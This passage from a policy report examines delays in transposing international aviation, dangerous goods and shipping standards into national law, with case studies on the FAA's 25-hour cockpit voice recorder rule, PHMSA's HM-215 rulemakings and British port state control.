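The overall average rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. ICAO (2025), a paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly, gives 67.71% for the same date, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion here.

States have improved their rules much faster than their enforcement. Over ten years, the score for regulations rose by nine points and the score for resolving safety issues by two. In 2024, ICAO's Western and Central African region scored 77.8% for regulations, slightly above the European and North Atlantic region's 77.2%. But it scored 35.7% for resolving safety issues, compared with 70.5% in the European region.

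This is probably partly because some states copy their aviation regulations from other countries. A government can do this in one step, and ICAO found that states which had adopted or adapted rules from elsewhere had improved their legislation. But 35% of those states had no established and comprehensive process for updating the rules when ICAO amended its annexes. Their regulations may match ICAO's standards when first copied and then fall behind.

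### What the scores can show about delay

A third of ICAO's members have trouble establishing adequate procedures for amending their aviation laws or regulations on time. Some have no detailed instructions for handling the letters in which ICAO announces amendments. Others do not involve the necessary lawyers and engineers, set no realistic deadline for each step, or have procedures that do not cover publishing the new rule. ICAO also blames a shortage of people qualified to write rules. About half of states have not properly implemented a procedure for amendments to airworthiness rules, which govern whether an aircraft is fit to fly.

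This is good evidence that late transposition is common, but it does not show how long the delays are. A diligent official may update the rules every year without a written procedure, and a state with an excellent procedure may have nobody to carry it out.

The 74.9% for operating regulations also does not mean that the average state has transposed three quarters of ICAO's standards, because the audit questions cover broad duties and ICAO updates them only every few years. ICAO used the 2020 edition of the questions until mid-2025, when it switched to one that took account of later amendments. A state that missed a 2022 amendment would probably have lost no points for it before then.

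Scores can also be out of date, because a state's score stays the same between checks even if its rules or inspectors change. ICAO has 193 member states, and from 2022 to 2024 it carried out 97 activities under the programme, including workshops and off-site checks as well as audits. Governments postponed another ten.

Repeat audits at least show that states can regress. Over ten years, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a state's score rose from one audit to the next, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15. Missed amendments could explain some of the falls, as could the loss of experienced inspectors to airlines, which can often pay more.

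A rule adopted on time may still have little effect if the authority cannot enforce it. About 40% of states have not implemented procedures for escalating penalties, such as fines and suspensions, when an airline fails to correct a known problem in time. About 45% have not finished setting up a full programme of airline inspections. At the end of 2024, nine significant safety concerns, ICAO's most serious kind of finding, remained unresolved. ICAO attributes them to six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

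### How well states report their differences

Filed differences could in principle provide the missing dates, because ICAO asks each state when its differences will end. If every state answered accurately, anyone with access to the filings could calculate the lag for each standard.

ICAO also asks governments to report compliance, as in its 2024 letter on helicopter standards, *Adoption of Amendment 25 to Annex 6, Part III*. A government's failure to reply does not show whether it has changed its rules.

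Many states do not reliably report how their rules and practices differ from ICAO standards. ICAO found that just over 60% of audited states had an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO of them. States can file through an online compliance checklist, which 43% used between 2022 and 2024. Publication is much worse, with 80% of states having difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook that pilots and airlines consult. A foreign crew flying into the country may therefore be unaware of a difference that ICAO knows about.

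This is difficult partly because national practice counts as well as national law. An official has to understand the standard, read the country's regulations and find out what its airports and airlines actually do. A state with a sound procedure may still lack the people to follow it.

A count of filed differences would also be misleading, because a careful administration may file a long list while a negligent one files nothing. In a draft resolution it put to the ICAO Assembly in 2022, the United States noted that the number of notified differences was rising. States may have been departing from the standards more often, or they may have become better at reporting. A difference also doesn't always mean that a state's rule is weaker. The United States intends to file a difference for its voice recorder rule even though the rule covers more aircraft than ICAO's standard.

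### The 25-hour voice recorder

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversations, radio calls and other cockpit sounds, and records over the oldest material once its memory is full. American rules required it to keep only the last two hours, so a crew that flew on after a near miss could erase the evidence without meaning to.

In 2016 ICAO adopted a standard requiring commercial transport aeroplanes of more than 27,000 kg built from 1 January 2021 to carry recorders that keep the last 25 hours. ICAO chose 25 hours to cover the longest flights, plus delays and the time needed to secure the recording afterwards. The first aircraft had to comply between four and five years after the vote, which is much more notice than for most ICAO amendments.

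A July 2017 incident in San Francisco showed why the longer recording was useful. An Air Canada Airbus lined up to land on a taxiway where other airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, the recorder had erased its recording of the approach. In October 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, recommended 25-hour recorders for all new aircraft required to carry one.

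The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes US aviation rules, did not propose the change until 4 December 2023. The background section of that proposal, FAA (2023), goes from the 2018 recommendation to a safety summit in March 2023, where the agency promised to start work on a rule. Dangerous runway encounters had occurred in New York and Austin earlier that year, and the recordings from all four aircraft had been lost.

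Before the FAA finished its rule, Congress passed an act, dated 16 May 2024, that barred operators from flying airliners built more than a year after that date unless the aircraft had a 25-hour recorder. The FAA published its final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), on 2 February 2026. The rule kept Congress's date for airliners and added later dates for other aircraft. The table counts the months from ICAO's original date and from 1 January 2022, the date to which Europe postponed its own requirement.

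| US step | Date | Months after 1 January 2021 | Months after 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA proposes the rule | 4 December 2023 | 35 | 23 |
| Congress passes the act | 16 May 2024 | 40 | 28 |
| The act applies to new airliners | 16 May 2025 | 52 | 40 |
| FAA publishes the final rule | 2 February 2026 | 61 | 49 |
| The rule applies to new heavy aircraft with 29 seats or fewer | 2 February 2027 | 73 | 61 |

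The domestic lag for airliners was 52 months from the original date. It ended in May 2025 because the act bound operators directly, before the FAA issued its final rule. Counting to the final rule would add almost nine months in which airlines already had the duty. For heavy aircraft with few seats, such as large business jets, the lag will be 73 months.

### Why the starting date moved

Europe had legislated before ICAO set its standard. Its aviation safety agency proposed a 15-hour recorder in 2013, and a regulation of December 2015 raised this to 25 hours, effective 1 January 2021. If Europe had kept to that date, it would have had no domestic lag.

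The pandemic then delayed deliveries, pushing aircraft built for delivery in 2020 into 2021, when they would have needed new recorders. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2036* (2020) moved the requirement to 1 January 2022. The European Commission adopted the change on 9 December 2020, and it took effect on 31 December, the day before the old deadline. The FAA's documents still give 2021 as the European date.

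ICAO was also considering a postponement. In October 2020 the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2020/1584* (2020) instructed member states to support it, because a delay posed no significant safety risk and would spare airlines and manufacturers the cost of refitting new aircraft. It also instructed them to report full compliance once ICAO had adopted the change. ICAO's new date was therefore probably 1 January 2022 as well, which would make the American lag for airliners 40 months. The lag is long from either ICAO date, and the pandemic accounts for at most a year of the gap between ICAO's original date and the US one.

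### The FAA's reasons and what manufacturers had done

The FAA explains its rule in detail but says little about why it took seven years after ICAO's vote to propose it. Cost is an unlikely reason. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and in some cases costs about the same. The total extra cost for all new aircraft over twenty years would be at most $69.7 million at a 7% discount rate, and the rule would break even if it prevented five deaths.

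The benefits were harder to estimate. A longer recording can prevent an accident only indirectly, if it helps investigators find the cause of an earlier one and that leads to a better procedure. US agencies have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and the FAA said it lacked the data to calculate how much this rule would reduce risk. That could have made it easy to put other work first, though the FAA does not say so.

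The 26 months from proposal to final rule are better documented. The FAA received 114 comments, and 37 of the commenters worried about pilots' privacy. The agency replied that existing limits on its use of recordings would still apply. Manufacturers of smaller aircraft asked for more time to certify new equipment. While the FAA was considering these points, the act of Congress took away its discretion over the date for airliners. For aircraft outside the act, the agency allowed one year for heavy types and three for lighter ones. Three months after publication, it had to correct numbering and wording errors in three sections (FAA, 2026).

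Twenty commenters also wanted the FAA to require recorders with longer recording times in existing aircraft. The FAA declined, citing an equipment cost of about $582 million before discounting and a clause in the act that protected its original proposal from delay. Congress had already ordered operators to refit existing airliners by May 2030, which the ICAO standard for new aircraft did not require.

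An industry standard for 25-hour recorders had existed since September 2013, and the FAA reported in 2023 that several companies were already making them. Aircraft manufacturers had probably changed many of their large models to carry them, since the FAA thought that new aircraft intended for international service would "likely already comply" because of the ICAO and European rules. It had no count of these aircraft. Until May 2025, US law allowed a new airliner that flew only in American airspace to carry a two-hour recorder.

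Recorders had changed less on aircraft below ICAO's weight limit. Bombardier, Dassault, Embraer, Gulfstream and ATR all make aircraft too light to fall under the ICAO and European requirements, and those aircraft still carried two-hour recorders. The FAA's rule will cover new ones from February 2029. ICAO set no date for them, so there is no domestic lag to measure for this part of the rule.

The FAA's wider coverage is also why the United States will still file a difference with ICAO. ICAO decides which aircraft need the longer recording by weight, while American rules go mainly by type of operation. The US had already filed a difference on the subject before 2023. Treating the new filing as a sign of lateness would wrongly class the US as behind, even though its law has gone further than the standard.

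An older American rule about the same device took even longer. In January 1996 an airliner landed hard short of a runway in Nashville, and its 30-minute recorder taped over the landing. The NTSB recommended two-hour recorders that December, and the FAA adopted them on 7 March 2008, more than eleven years later. This interval is not a domestic lag in the sense used here, because it starts with a national recommendation rather than an ICAO amendment, but it suggests that the slow start on the 25-hour rule had precedent. The 2008 rule also changed requirements for flight data recorders, power supplies and the recording of text messages, and the FAA had to settle all of these changes before any could take effect.

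### When the date comes before the equipment

Aircraft distress tracking has had a different problem. ICAO wanted airliners in distress to transmit information automatically, at least once a minute, so that the airline could determine their position. The standard covers aeroplanes over 27,000 kg that were first issued an airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2024.

ICAO amended the requirement twice before it applied. The second amendment postponed the standard's applicability date to 1 January 2025, the later of the two dates that ICAO's *Annex 6 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022) gives for that amendment. Several governments still exempted aircraft that could not comply by then.

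Distress tracking requires more coordination than a voice recorder, which can go into an aircraft without anyone else changing their equipment. Manufacturers have to design and certify the transmitters, regulators have to write requirements, and rescue and air traffic services need procedures for using the signals. Tracking also needs a shared database of positions, which did not exist when ICAO began. Passing a national law on the day of the ICAO vote would not have made any of this ready sooner.

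In a paper to the ICAO Assembly in August 2022, the United States said that some applicability dates "were not achievable from the outset, on a global scale". It gave distress tracking as an example and suggested that ICAO had misjudged how complicated some standards would be to implement. It asked ICAO to work out in advance which steps depended on others. It also suggested issuing some new requirements as recommendations first, then making them binding once the technology was ready, and setting separate dates for the parts of a large change.

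The same paper listed the 25-hour recorder among the standards that states were struggling to apply. That example is much weaker, because sixteen months later the FAA wrote that the technology already existed and that a one-year deadline would be enough. The pandemic had disrupted deliveries, but by 2022 the US was late mainly because it had not written a rule.

Airlines took up the complaint through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). IATA's *Implementation of New Mandates in Aircraft Operation* (2025) notes that a new aircraft takes at least five to ten years to design and certify, and sometimes fifteen. Manufacturers then build the type for 25 to 30 years, so a new equipment rule often arrives while the type is still in production. IATA says that unrealistic deadlines have left much of the industry in breach, and that governments have had to improvise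 differing exemptions to keep airlines flying. It wants ICAO to check supply chains and allow for shocks such as a pandemic when it sets deadlines.

IATA has an interest in later dates because airlines pay for the equipment and face the penalties. Its paper gives no count of the aircraft that fail to comply. ICAO's own postponements support IATA's case on distress tracking. On runway overrun alerts, which warn pilots that they may not be able to stop in time, IATA was forecasting that airlines would miss the 1 January 2026 deadline for new aircraft.

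Another of its examples fits the argument less well. ICAO changed how airports rate the strength of their runways and taxiways, and airports had to publish the new ratings by November 2024. The standard had been effective since July 2020, so governments and airports had more than four years to prepare, and no manufacturer had to redesign an aircraft. Even so, IATA reports that compliance was incomplete after the deadline. More time would not necessarily have fixed this, because the work could have remained a low priority.

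### Separating delay in law from delay in equipment

Legal delay lasts until national law requires the new equipment, while equipment delay lasts until the equipment is installed in the aircraft. Either can be the longer of the two, and they need different remedies.

Suppliers of the 25-hour recorder were ready, so more American rule-writers or an earlier act of Congress could have shortened the legal delay. Faster legislation on distress tracking would have created a duty that many airlines could not meet, and governments would have had to grant more exemptions. In Europe in 2020, the law was ready on time, but late deliveries made the deadline expensive to meet, so the Commission changed it.

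An ICAO official who sees that a country does not require distress tracking cannot tell from that alone whether its ministry forgot to legislate or its airlines could not buy the equipment. The date on a regulation does not show why it was late either, because the government may have deliberately waited until manufacturers were ready.

Rules that apply only to new aircraft also take effect slowly after they become law. The FAA counted 23,273 existing US aircraft that need a voice recorder and expects owners to replace about 78% of them over twenty years. Without a requirement to refit, some 5,000 of today's aircraft could still be flying with two-hour recorders in the mid-2040s. A US rule that met ICAO's original date would have saved the New York and Austin recordings only if the aircraft involved had been built after the start of 2021. Congress's 2030 refit deadline will therefore help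 investigators more over the next few years than the rule for new aircraft.

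## What happens when the next amendment arrives before the last one is law?

A single late amendment may be an exception. The international rules for transporting dangerous goods are a better test because a new edition comes out every two years and each government has to adopt it again. The United States has a long public record of adopting new editions, and it has become slower. It made the 2023–2024 edition compulsory only after the next one had replaced it, and the 2025–2026 edition will probably expire before the US adopts it.

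### How a new edition reaches a shipper

Dangerous goods include petrol, fireworks, lithium batteries and many industrial chemicals. Every two years, a United Nations committee of experts revises the UN Model Regulations, which cover all of these goods. The regulations sort substances into hazard classes, give them identification numbers and set out how to pack and label them. Despite their name, the Model Regulations are non-binding recommendations.

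ICAO incorporates the changes into its Technical Instructions for air transport, and IMO into its International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code (IMDG Code). Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention requires states to ensure compliance with the Technical Instructions, and the IMDG Code has been mandatory under SOLAS since 2004. New Technical Instructions apply from 1 January of every odd-numbered year. The matching IMDG amendment is usually optional during that year and mandatory from the next.

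The US has its own Hazardous Materials Regulations, which also cover road and rail. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) writes them, as the Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA) did before it. The regulations let a shipper follow the Technical Instructions or the IMDG Code on a journey that is partly by air or sea, but only the edition named in the regulations. To name a new edition, PHMSA has to publish a proposal and allow time for public comment before it can make a new rule.

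### Three decades of American rules

The docket numbers for these rules start with HM-215. The table lists ten of the rules and shows the lag for each from the January in which its air edition began. Recent lags for the IMDG Code are a year shorter.

| Rule | Edition | International date | US proposal | Final rule | Months to final rule | Mandatory compliance | Domestic lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
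| HM-215A | 1995–96 | 1 Jan 1995 | 18 July 1994 | 29 Dec 1994 | 0 | 1 Oct 1996 | 21 |
| HM-215B | 1997–98 | 1 Jan 1997 | 25 Oct 1996 | 6 May 1997 | 4 | 1 Oct 1998 | 21 |
| HM-215C | 1999–2000 | 1 Jan 1999 | 18 Aug 1998 | 5 Mar 1999 | 2 | 1 Oct 2000 | 21 |
| HM-215E | 2003–04 | 1 Jan 2003 | – | 31 July 2003 | 7 | 1 Oct 2004 | 21 |
| HM-215L | 2013–14 | 1 Jan 2013 | – | 7 Jan 2013 | 0 | – | – |
| HM-215N | 2017–18 | 1 Jan 2017 | – | 30 Mar 2017 | 3 | – | – |
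| HM-215O | 2019–20 | 1 Jan 2019 | – | 11 May 2020 | 16 | – | – |
| HM-215P | 2021–22 | 1 Jan 2021 | – | 26 July 2022 | 19 | – | – |
| HM-215Q | 2023–24 | 1 Jan 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 10 Apr 2024 | 15 | 10 Apr 2025 | 27 |
| HM-215R | 2025–26 | 1 Jan 2025 | 10 Feb 2026 | none by early Dec 2026 | more than 23 | – | more than 23 |

The first rule in the table, RSPA's *Implementation of the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code* (1994), came out three days before the edition it adopted began. PHMSA's list of past rules shows that the agency was still nearly as fast in 2013, when it published the final rule six days into the new edition. By 2022 the agency was much slower. Luczak's *PHMSA Issues 'International Harmonization' Rule* reported that year's final rule when the edition being adopted had five months left to run.

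The domestic lag has grown less than the delay to the final rule. In the four early rounds with a known compliance date, RSPA made the changes compulsory on 1 October of the edition's second year, even when the final rule was seven months late, as in RSPA's *Harmonization With the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code* (2003). Companies had 14 to 21 months to adapt after each final rule. In 2024 PHMSA gave them only 12, so the domestic lag doesn't show all of the delay to the final rule.

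A country can take longer to make a single requirement binding than to adopt the edition that contains it. From 1 January 1994, SOLAS required anyone who packed dangerous goods into a freight container to certify that they had packed it properly. RSPA adopted this requirement in its December 1994 rule because the US is a party to SOLAS, but American companies did not have to comply until October 1996, 33 months after the international date.

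### The 2023–2024 edition

This edition had been in use for five months when PHMSA proposed to adopt it. The agency received 21 sets of comments, most of them supportive. It published the final rule, PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2024), on 10 April 2024. The rule took effect a month later, but companies had until 10 April 2025 to comply. The domestic lag to that deadline was 27 months for air transport and 15 months for the IMDG Code, which had become mandatory internationally on 1 January 2024.

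ICAO's 2025–2026 edition took effect on 1 January 2025, and for the next three months American companies dealt with three generations of rules. For a lorry journey within the US, a company could follow either the regulations as they stood before the 2024 rule, which matched the 2021–2022 edition, or the amended regulations, which were based on the 2023–2024 edition. For an international flight, it needed the 2025–2026 edition, which the American regulations did not yet refer to.

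Adopting an expired edition is still useful, because each edition amends the one before and many of the changes carry over. The 2024 rule added an entry for a cobalt powder that tests had shown to be toxic when inhaled, and ended an exception for small lithium batteries on aircraft. PHMSA expected the rule as a whole to save between $6.3 million and $14.7 million a year, so the cost to industry probably didn't cause the delay.

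### The 2025–2026 edition

The UN published the Model Regulations behind this edition in October 2023. PHMSA opened its file the same year, according to the docket number, but did not publish its proposal, *Hazardous Materials* (2026), until 10 February 2026, when the edition had been in use for 13 months. In the proposal, PHMSA gives 1 January 2025 as the date the matching IMDG amendment became mandatory. That looks a year too early, because in December 2024 the agency was still describing shippers as about to start using the amendment.

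Comments closed on 13 April 2026, and no final rule had appeared by early December. Meanwhile, in August 2026, PHMSA finalized a separate package of rules that it had proposed in 2025 (J. J. Keller, *PHMSA finalizes HM-268 series of rules*, 2026).

The 2025–2026 Technical Instructions expire on 31 December 2026. If PHMSA published its final rule the next day and again gave companies a year to comply, the domestic lag would be 36 months, and the 2027–2028 edition would be half over by the compliance deadline. PHMSA can't simply add the newer text to the pending rule, because the public has not had a chance to comment on it. According to a Federal Register notice, international experts were already considering proposals in 2026 for the edition that will start in 2029.

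### When the lag is as long as the cycle

Each edition is current for 24 months, so the time it is both current and compulsory in the US is 24 months minus the domestic lag. If the lag is 24 months or more, there is no such period. The old lag of 21 months left three months. The 1995–1996 edition, for example, became compulsory in the US on 1 October 1996 and expired at the end of December. With a lag of 27 months, an edition had expired before any American company had to follow it.

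Even when RSPA was publishing its rules almost on time, US law required companies to follow the current edition for only an eighth of its life. Companies shipping abroad often had to follow it sooner, because other countries required it.

RSPA allowed the long transition so that companies could use up their printed labels, shipping papers and containers. Companies needed that time more when the rules changed often. In 1994 companies objected to new identification numbers for materials shipped hot, because the existing numbers had become mandatory only in October 1993. One company asked for extra time to use up its large supplies of markings. RSPA changed the numbers anyway and relied on the transition period to limit the confusion. A shorter amendment cycle can therefore lengthen the lag, if regulators give companies more time to make up for the frequent changes.

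### Permission to comply early

For years the US has dealt with the overlap by letting companies use a new edition before they have to. In the 1990s, RSPA did this by first issuing a short rule that named the new editions, then taking longer over the detailed changes to its own regulations.

In 1996, RSPA allowed only 30 days for comments, hoping to finish the full rule by the time the new edition took effect (RSPA, 1996). It missed that date, but two weeks earlier it had published a short rule that let shippers use the new edition. According to RSPA's *Hazardous Materials* (1997), shippers could choose between the old and new editions until 1 June 1997.

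Two years later RSPA published another short rule, the two-page *Harmonization with the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code* (1998). It came out ten weeks after the proposal because nobody had objected to updating the references. RSPA wrote that the rule would spare American companies "a dual system of regulations".

More recently, PHMSA has issued notices promising not to enforce the old rules against companies that follow the new edition. PHMSA's *Notice of Enforcement Policy Regarding International Standards* (2022) came out five weeks before the 2023–2024 edition took effect, and PHMSA's *Notice of Enforcement Policy Regarding International Standards* (2024) came out three weeks before the next one did. Four other federal agencies, including the FAA and the Coast Guard, follow the same policy. The promise covers journeys that are partly by air or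 sea. Goods labelled under the new edition may also travel by road and rail, but the 2024 notice requires them to have suitable emergency information when they do. PHMSA's final rule, published in 2024, backdated the permission to comply to 1 January 2023.

A notice gives companies less security than the short rules did. PHMSA called the 2022 notice temporary and wrote that its guidance lacked the force of law. The agency can change or withdraw a notice at any time. Both notices also have limits. The 2022 notice did not cover portable tanks made of fibre-reinforced plastic, and the 2024 notice still requires prior approval for certain fire-suppression devices. The 2024 notice names only the 2025–2026 edition, so companies will need another notice or a rule to get the same protection for the next edition.

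Above all, a notice cannot make anyone comply. New incidents and tests have shown that tetramethylammonium hydroxide, a corrosive chemical used in making computer chips, is also toxic, and the international texts now classify it as both. American shippers may use the new classification, but US law won't require them to until PHMSA adopts it. The same is true of a new rule that certain lithium and sodium batteries sent by air be charged to no more than 30% of their capacity. A company that finds a new rule expensive can keep following the old one wherever only US law applies.

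Delay can also cause existing rules to lapse. In 2017 PHMSA added temporary provisions for polymerizing substances, chemicals that can react with themselves and release heat. The provisions expired on 2 January 2019, and PHMSA did not extend them until its May 2020 rule. They were due to expire again in January 2023, so PHMSA promised in the 2022 notice to take no action against companies that kept following them.

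When people may follow either the old rules or the new ones, others have to understand both. The 1994 rule let domestic shippers describe a substance as either "poisonous" or "toxic", the newer international term. One commenter warned that emergency crews would find the same product under different labels, but RSPA thought the flexibility justified this.

### Why the rules come later now

PHMSA does not say why its rules have slowed down. It says each rule requires it to review every international change for cost and effect on safety, and to get approval to refer to the new texts. An act of Congress requires the agency to keep American rules generally consistent with the international ones, but the agency may reject changes that are unnecessary or unsafe.

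Public opposition doesn't explain the delay. RSPA received nearly 120 comments in 1994 and finished the rule a little over five months after proposing it. RSPA's *Harmonization With the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code* (1999) drew about 30 comments and took between six and seven months. PHMSA received 21 sets of comments on the 2023 proposal and took more than ten months to finish the rule.

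Most of the extra delay comes before the proposal. Measured from the start of its edition, the 2024 final rule came out about 13 months later than the 1999 one. More than nine of those months were due to PHMSA making its proposal later, and only about four to it taking longer to finish the rule. RSPA used to publish its proposals two to six months before an edition began, while PHMSA published its last two five and 13 months after. Allowing more time for comments or reviewing them faster would do little to reduce the delay before the proposal.

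One explanation for the delays is that changing the regulations is slow and becomes slower after a new administration takes office, according to *PHMSA Issues Notice of Enforcement* by the ICC Compliance Center, which trains and supplies shippers. This could have delayed the 2026 proposal, which also had to deal with executive orders on deregulation issued in 2025. But the 2017 final rule came out only ten weeks after a change of president, and the 2020 and 2024 rules were very late even though there had been no recent change of president.

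### Changes the US does not adopt

A final rule does not adopt everything in an edition. After charcoal caught fire on several ships, IMO stopped letting shippers use a standard test to exempt their charcoal from the IMDG Code. PHMSA proposes to keep the test. It argues that the fires mainly involved loose bulk cargo, that there have been no such incidents in the US, and that the new requirements would burden sellers of bagged barbecue charcoal. Exporters may follow the stricter IMDG rules, so a company selling both at home and abroad could have to handle the same product in two ways even after the US adopts the edition.

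Sometimes the US is ahead. The 2025–2026 edition requires a package's manufacturing mark to be on a non-removable part, which US regulations have required since 2000.

The definition of an aerosol shows how long a deliberate difference can last. In 1997 RSPA refused to adopt the international definition, which includes cans containing only gas, because a can full of butane is more dangerous than one that uses butane only to push out a liquid. Companies asked for the international definition again during the 2023–2024 round. PHMSA replied that it had not included the change in its proposal and so could not add it without further review and comment. J. J. Keller reports that PHMSA added gas-only cans to the definition in the separate package of August 2026, 29 years after the first refusal.

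## Does late legislation mean late compliance?

Shipping companies often follow an IMO amendment before their own government has made it law, because foreign ports can detain ships that don't comply. Britain's Department for Transport gave this as a reason for not hurrying its overdue shipping regulations. The argument is fairly convincing for ships that trade abroad, although the evidence is indirect. The argument fails for ships that never leave home waters and for rules that an inspector can't check in port.

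### How a foreign port enforces an amendment

The flag state has primary responsibility for a ship. IMO's *Port State Control* describes inspection by the port state as a "second line of defence". Governments coordinate these inspections through nine regional agreements. The Paris MoU (memorandum of understanding) covers much of Europe and Canada, and the Tokyo MoU covers Asia and the Pacific. The US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

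Under the Paris MoU, riskier ships get more inspections. A ship's risk profile depends partly on how other ships with the same flag have done in past inspections. On board, the inspector checks the certificates and looks round the ship, and examines it more closely if a certificate is missing or something seems wrong. The inspector can then record a deficiency, order a repair before the ship sails, or detain it. The Paris MoU's *Guidelines on detention and action taken* (2026) list the lack of a valid certificate as a ground for detention.

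A ship that inspectors keep detaining is banned from the region's ports. The ban gets longer each time and may become permanent the third or fourth time, according to *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026*, a guidance note from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

Under the Indian Ocean MOU's *IO MOU Revised*, port inspectors apply the amendments that are in force and that the port state has accepted. A port state that raised no objection counts as having accepted them, so a flag state's delay in legislating does not change which rules the inspector applies.

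Registering a ship in a country outside the treaty does little to help its owner avoid the rules, because inspectors must treat such ships no more favourably than others. A state that never joined a treaty cannot issue the treaty's certificates, so under the Paris guidelines a missing certificate is not enough to detain one of its ships. But the ship must substantially comply with the treaty before it sails. The Indian Ocean agreement also rules out more favourable treatment for ships from flag states that are not party to a treaty as amended, so a ship may have to meet an amendment abroad even if its flag state objected to it.

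Classification societies, which issue many official certificates on behalf of flag states, add commercial pressure to comply. The Paris MoU ranks societies with at least 60 inspections over three years, and 31 organisations qualified in 2025, according to *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*, a summary from IIMS, an institute for marine surveyors. A society's ranking affects the risk profiles of the ships it certifies. A society that ignored a new amendment because one flag state was late could get a worse ranking and have unhappy customers.

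Insurers generally want a ship to keep its certificates too, and inspectors check some insurance documents. IIMS's *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025* reports that the Tokyo MoU has agreed to a special round of checks on certificates of insurance against oil pollution.

### The British government's case

In a letter to the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, the Department for Transport argued that inspections in foreign ports kept standards consistent around the world, even when some countries' laws were behind.

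The department quantified the argument when it updated British rules on air pollution from ships. IMO had cut the global limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% on 1 January 2020. Peers were still debating the draft regulations in September 2021, more than 20 months later. The draft also contained overdue standards for nitrogen oxides from ships' engines.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships)* (2021) estimates that the international requirements missing from British law would cost UK-owned ships about £118 million a year. The department attributed only about £2 million of this, less than 2%, to its own regulations. It expected ships trading abroad to comply anyway to avoid detention, fines or bans, so the regulations would add costs only for ships that sailed solely between British ports. But the department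 assumed that foreign inspection works, and had not measured what fuel the ships were burning.

Lord Greenway, who took an interest in shipping, regretted the delay but supported the department's view of the industry. He said British ships had mostly made the changes needed to operate in areas that already had stricter sulphur limits. The minister, Baroness Vere, said compliance with maritime environmental rules was the norm. Both speeches are in Hansard's official record of the debate, *Merchant Shipping (Prevention of Air Pollution from Ships) (Amendment) Regulations 2021* (2021).

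Sulphur was also a favourable example for the government. British regulations made in 2014 to implement an EU directive already banned fuel with more than 0.5% sulphur in British waters from 2020. The gap in the law mainly concerned British-flagged ships outside UK and EU waters, which foreign inspectors could check at any port call.

Robert Courts, the shipping minister, also told the committee in October 2021 that Britain could often act under the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 without a specific regulation. Officials can detain a dangerously unsafe ship under section 95 or an undermanned one under section 49, and ignoring a detention notice is an offence under section 284. An owner who fails to take all reasonable steps to operate a ship safely can be prosecuted under section 100.

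These powers would help with an overloaded ship or one with broken fire pumps. They are much less useful against a ship with the wrong fuel, which may be safe to sail. Even when the rule concerns safety, a prosecutor using these powers has to show that the ship was dangerous or that the owner neglected a reasonable precaution. If a specific regulation is in place, the prosecutor usually has to show only that the ship broke it.

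### Objections from the House of Lords

The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee had already rejected the department's argument about voluntary compliance. In its *11th Report of Session 2021–22* (2021), it objected that the missing law made it harder to enforce the rules in British waters when necessary.

The memorandum supports this objection. Before the new regulations, if a foreign ship broke the new air pollution rules, British inspectors could record a deficiency against it, detain it for a time or make it pump out its fuel. But they could do this only while the ship was in port or at anchor, not while it was passing through British waters, and they could not seek a fine through the courts. The regulations also made it easier to take action against owners and managers as well as the ship's master.

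In the September debate Baroness Randerson, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the memorandum contradicted the claim that operators tend to comply. That goes too far, because weak penalties do not show that ships were breaking the rules, and the same memorandum predicts that ships on international routes will follow them. It also says court action is extremely rare, so the threat of a fine may have had little effect. Her point is stronger as a criticism of relying on good behaviour, because Britain had few options if a ship did break the rules.

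The department conceded that without the regulations it could not effectively enforce the requirements on UK-owned ships sailing only between British ports. Foreign inspectors never see these ships, and Britain's own port state control doesn't cover those on the British register because it applies only to foreign-registered ships.

Vere told peers that in 2016 domestic shipping produced 11% of the UK's domestic emissions of nitrogen oxides and 7% of its sulphur dioxide. Since the 2014 regulations already limited sulphur in British waters, the engine standards probably accounted for most of the £2 million cost for domestic ships.

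Bilge alarms, which warn the crew when water collects at the bottom of a ship, are a clearer example of a rule that foreign inspectors don't enforce. In 2009, after an accident, British investigators made recommendations that led to a requirement for these alarms, but the regulations came 12 years later. They applied to 425 British ships, and one peer put the cost of an alarm at £100, or about £42,500 for all of them. Randerson said in Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Cargo Ship) (Bilge Alarm) Regulations 2021* (2021) that there had been nine similar incidents since 1996. The department had at first thought it disproportionate to legislate for so few vessels.

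This was a domestic rule, not an IMO amendment, and some owners may have fitted alarms before the law required them. But no foreign port had a reason to detain a ship for lacking an alarm, and owners who did nothing faced little risk.

The department's argument also relies on other countries keeping their own inspection laws up to date. Britain was slow to do this, and did not replace its 2011 port state control regulations until 2026. The minister, Lord Hendy, told peers that the new regulations added treaties Britain had joined since 2011, which it would now enforce against foreign ships (Hansard's *Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026)). If many governments leave enforcement to foreign ports, some of those ports will lack the legal powers to do it. Courts denied that Britain would ever adopt such a policy.

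### What inspections show about behaviour

Inspectors detain few of the ships they visit. The worldwide figures below come from IMO (2023) for the first three years and the Nautical Institute's *Casualties, fatigue and port state control at the IMO* (2025) for the last two.

| Year | Inspections | Detentions | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 63,761 | 1,530 | 2.4% |
| 2021 | 74,574 | 1,746 | 2.3% |
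| 2022 | 81,346 | 2,160 | 2.7% |
| 2023 | 88,658 | 2,802 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 90,381 | 2,598 | 2.9% |

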